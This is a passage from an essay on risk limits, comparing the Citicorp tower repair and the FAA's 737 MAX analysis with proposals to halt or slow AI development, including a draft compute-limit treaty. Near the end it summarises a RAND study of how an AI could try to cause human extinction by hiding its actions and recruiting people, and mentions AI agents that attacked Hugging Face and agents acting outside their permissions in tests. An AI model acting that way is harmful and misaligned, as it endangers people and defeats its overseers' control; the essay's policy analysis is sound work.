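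He combined wind-tunnel results with the city's weather records and calculated that each year there was a 1 in 16 chance of a storm strong enough to bring down the tower, or 1 in 55 if the tower's damper was working. The damper, a 410-ton concrete block on springs, reduced swaying but needed electricity, which a storm might cut off.

LeMessurier told Citicorp on 2 August, five days after working through the figures. Within hours his office arranged emergency generators for the damper. For about two months, welders covered more than 200 joints with steel plates at night while staff used the offices by day. Forecasters sent wind predictions four times a day, and the city and the Red Cross planned to evacuate the neighbourhood if a storm came. Leslie Robertson, an engineer advising on the repair, refused to count the damper as protection because nobody had proved that it worked as a safety device.

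Estimates of the cost range from 4.3 million dollars to more than 8 million, for a tower that had cost 175 million. LeMessurier calculated that the repaired tower could withstand a 700-year storm without the damper. By his figures, the repair avoided an average loss of

(1/16 − 1/700) × $175 million ≈ $10.7 million

a year, before counting any lives.

LeMessurier's 1 in 16 was probably far too high. Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later recalculated the wind loads, using data from a tower of similar proportions. According to NIST's *Blown Away*, a tower strong enough for winds on its flat sides would also have withstood corner winds, even with bolts. Duthinh then examined the original wind-tunnel results in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*. He thinks LeMessurier treated a corner wind as two side winds blowing at full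 strength at once, although gusts on two sides don't peak together. In their journal article, Park, Duthinh and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the history of the repair may deserve another look.

The repair was still a sensible decision. Over thirty years, 8 million dollars would have been a fair price for removing an annual risk of only about 1 in 650, again without counting lives. A cheap precaution can therefore be justified without an accurate probability, since LeMessurier's estimate could have been 40 times too high and the repair would still have been worth its price.

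Citicorp handled the public less well. It said in a press release that the engineers "have assured us that there is no danger", and the full story came out only in 1995. The people who worked in the tower had no chance to decide whether to accept the risk. Coxon makes a similar complaint about AI executives.

### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November reminding pilots how to deal with the fault. Even after the directive, an FAA analysis of 3 December projected more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix the software, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

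The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same software activated. The two accidents killed 346 people.

The committee assumes that the planned fleet of 4,800 aircraft would fly for 30 years. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, the FAA's projection of 15.4 crashes comes to one for every

(4,800 × 30 × 3,000) ÷ 15.4 ≈ 28 million hours,

which is 36 times as frequent as the limit of one in a billion hours for a catastrophic failure. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the fleet's life as 45 years, which would make the rate 24 times the limit.

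The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, and its decision looks less reckless over that period. About 400 aircraft would have flown roughly 700,000 hours by then, which gives a 2.5 percent chance of another crash. Aerospace America reports that the FAA believed its directive was sufficient. But the analysis assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly if the software misfired. If only half did, the expected number of crashes before July would have been 1.25. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

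According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, a National Academies panel later made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's method, although the FAA declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the panel.

The FAA also reversed the burden of proof once it had approved the MAX. A manufacturer must show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable before the FAA approves an aircraft, but the FAA waited for evidence of danger before grounding the MAX. The day after the second crash, it said it had no data that would justify action, while regulators abroad were already grounding the aircraft. The FAA grounded it two days later.

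### Two rules for the same 10 percent

Those two standards of proof correspond to two ways of deciding about AI. Under a licensing rule, a developer must show that the risk is below a limit before building the system. Under a balancing rule, governments weigh how much each possible action lowers the risk against its disadvantages.

Most of the disagreement among experts doesn't matter under a licensing rule, because Hinton's 10 to 20 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent are both thousands of times above Russell's limit. Even Huang would need evidence for his estimate of zero. But without an agreed test of safety for superintelligence, the rule might amount to a permanent ban. It also doesn't account for what people lose by waiting, and a rule in one country doesn't stop a developer in another.

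A balancing rule requires an estimate of how far a halt would lower the risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

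The table shows how much each of these delays would reduce the risk if safety research cut it by a tenth each year, as in Bostrom's example. It also includes a worldwide halt of 20 years. In the table, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth 12 percent of one year's income, based on the value American agencies place on a life.

| Who halts, and for how long | A 10% risk falls to | Greatest cost worth paying | A 0.38% risk falls to | Greatest cost worth paying |
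|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States, 6 months | 9.5% | 0.6 years' income | 0.36% | 0.02 years' income |
| The United States and China, 2 years | 8.1% | 2.3 years' income | 0.31% | 0.09 years' income |
| The whole world, 20 years | 1.2% | 10.5 years' income | 0.05% | 0.4 years' income |

The largest values are too high, since nobody could give up ten years' income, but the pattern is clear enough. Raising the risk from 10 to 20 percent, the two ends of Hinton's range, doubles the value of a halt. Extending the halt from the United States to the whole world multiplies that value by 17.

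The headline risk estimate matters more when estimates differ as much as Hinton's and the superforecasters'. Suppose a 20-year halt cost people a tenth of their income every year, or two years' income in total. The halt would be well worth its cost at a 10 percent risk, but at 0.38 percent it would cost five times what it was worth.

A halt by one country could also backfire. The six-month pause in the first row lowers the risk by about half a percentage point. That reduction would disappear if the company that took the lead was 5 percent more likely to lose control of its system. A pause that led to no useful research would achieve nothing, even if every rival was equally careful.

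### Proposals to halt or slow down

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Tegmark leads, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Hinton and Bengio.

This is a licensing rule with no numerical limit on risk. Public support would partly answer Häggström's objection that a few companies are gambling with everyone's lives. The requirement for scientific consensus is harder to apply. AI researchers' estimates of the risk currently differ too widely to meet it, and somebody would have to decide how much agreement was enough.

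Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a full draft treaty in November 2025. It would work mainly by limiting the computation used to train a system, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed freely |

The upper limit is lower than the amount of computation used to train some well-known models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the limit. People could keep using existing systems, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need, and because improved methods keep making it possible to train more capable systems with the same amount.

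The treaty would also ban groups of more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, outside monitored buildings. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 62 million seconds,

or two years, to reach the upper limit. They would reach the lower one in a week, so somebody could still train a moderately large system in secret. Since better methods could make up for less computation, the treaty would restrict some research as well.

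The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could check the other's compliance. Members would use sanctions and visa bans to press other countries to join, and would disrupt attempts to build superintelligence if necessary. Scher and colleagues concede that people would lose useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the agreement could help authoritarian governments. They also say that the political will doesn't exist yet.

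Some proponents of a worldwide halt consider a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable because society guards strictly against far smaller dangers. This follows the reasoning of a licensing rule, which forbids an activity whose risk exceeds a set limit. They also argue that the halt must be worldwide because a partial one would gain too little time. This second argument depends on how much a halt would achieve. The case for a treaty needs both arguments, because a limit that binds only cautious countries wouldn't make anyone much safer.

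Amodei has asked for slower progress instead of a halt. According to the news agency ANI, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. A company can take that step with little disadvantage even if its rivals refuse, but evaluators will reduce the risk only if somebody can act on what they find. The other two steps depend on agreement because a company that slowed down alone would lose customers and might not lower the total risk.

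### The case against a halt

Huang considers the extinction warnings unscientific and, in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), also calls them irresponsible. If he is right about the risk, a halt would give up the benefits of AI and get nothing in return.

Donald Trump's objection to stopping or slowing AI development is about rivalry. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States leads China and will stay ahead. Some analysts think the first country with human-level AI could quickly develop superintelligence and dominate the world. If a rival would build it anyway, an American halt wouldn't prevent extinction and would give the rival that power.

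The argument holds against an American halt but is much weaker against a joint halt that both sides can verify. It also assumes that the winner could control what it had built. If each country had a 10 percent chance of losing control, winning the race would decide who ruled in the other 90 percent of cases, but it wouldn't protect the winner from extinction. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose the race, and that fear of falling behind could start a war. They think China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American sprint might prompt China to start racing.

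The advantage of developing superintelligence first is also uncertain. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines or stop its missiles, making the enemy's nuclear weapons useless. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts. If he is right, coming second would be less dangerous and there would be less reason to hurry.

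Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, accepts that AI could cause extinction but opposes shutting it down. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes studying with two colleagues whether an AI with the goal of killing everyone could succeed.

They concluded that even detonating all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, and that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave over 800,000 alive. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. A few hundred million tonnes of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. To succeed, the AI would have to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help it, hide its actions, and keep operating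 after society collapsed.

This is a good reason to doubt that extinction would be easy, though a takeover that left survivors wouldn't need all four abilities. Vermeer's case against a halt is weaker. He says that shutting AI down makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits, and that they shouldn't give these up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". But people who care a lot about the benefits could still choose a halt if it removed enough risk. Uncertainty doesn't favour going ahead, since the true risk could be higher or lower than the estimate.

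Vermeer recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting powerful greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and funding AI-safety research. These measures would be useful however large or small the risk from AI is, and governments could adopt them whether or not AI development is halted.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also favour policies of this kind, doubt that AI is exceptional. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect it to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, giving companies and governments time to find and fix problems. They think restricting advanced AI to a few approved organisations would concentrate power and make society more vulnerable if one of those organisations failed. Scher and colleagues' concession about authoritarian governments supports part of this objection. If AI is an ordinary technology, a halt would have major downsides and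 remove very little risk.

Their argument depends on the danger growing as people put AI to use. If an AI can escape while its developers are still testing it, slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers no protection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did harm outside OpenAI while the company was still testing them.

### Risk limits in current AI policy

Most limits that developers and regulators have set for AI describe what a system can do or how much harm would count as a disaster. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework requires OpenAI to judge whether its safeguards are good enough once a model reaches a capability threshold, but it sets no maximum probability of severe harm.

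California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. Unlike HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, the law sets no maximum yearly probability.

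The EU's code of practice comes closer. Developers who sign it must define levels of risk and decide in advance which they will accept. They must base the levels on a system's capabilities and may add estimates of risk. A company could therefore choose a probability as its limit, but the code doesn't require it to.

Capability thresholds have a practical advantage because a developer can test whether a model can write a working cyberattack but can't measure the probability that it will end civilisation. Just as the NRC adopted a core-damage benchmark that engineers could calculate, an AI regulator could set a maximum rate for events that happen often enough to count, such as agents acting outside their permissions during tests. Meeting that limit wouldn't show that the risk of extinction was low, but exceeding it would give a regulator grounds to intervene before a disaster.

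By late 2026, governments had begun to restrict advanced models without using such a limit. In June, for example, the United States used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated a 25 percent chance that a major government would restrict a model's first release by 2028, a 50 percent chance by 2030, and a 75 percent chance by 2034.

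Panel members who expected an early restriction cited Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which allows the European Commission to restrict or recall a model and was due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may release it.
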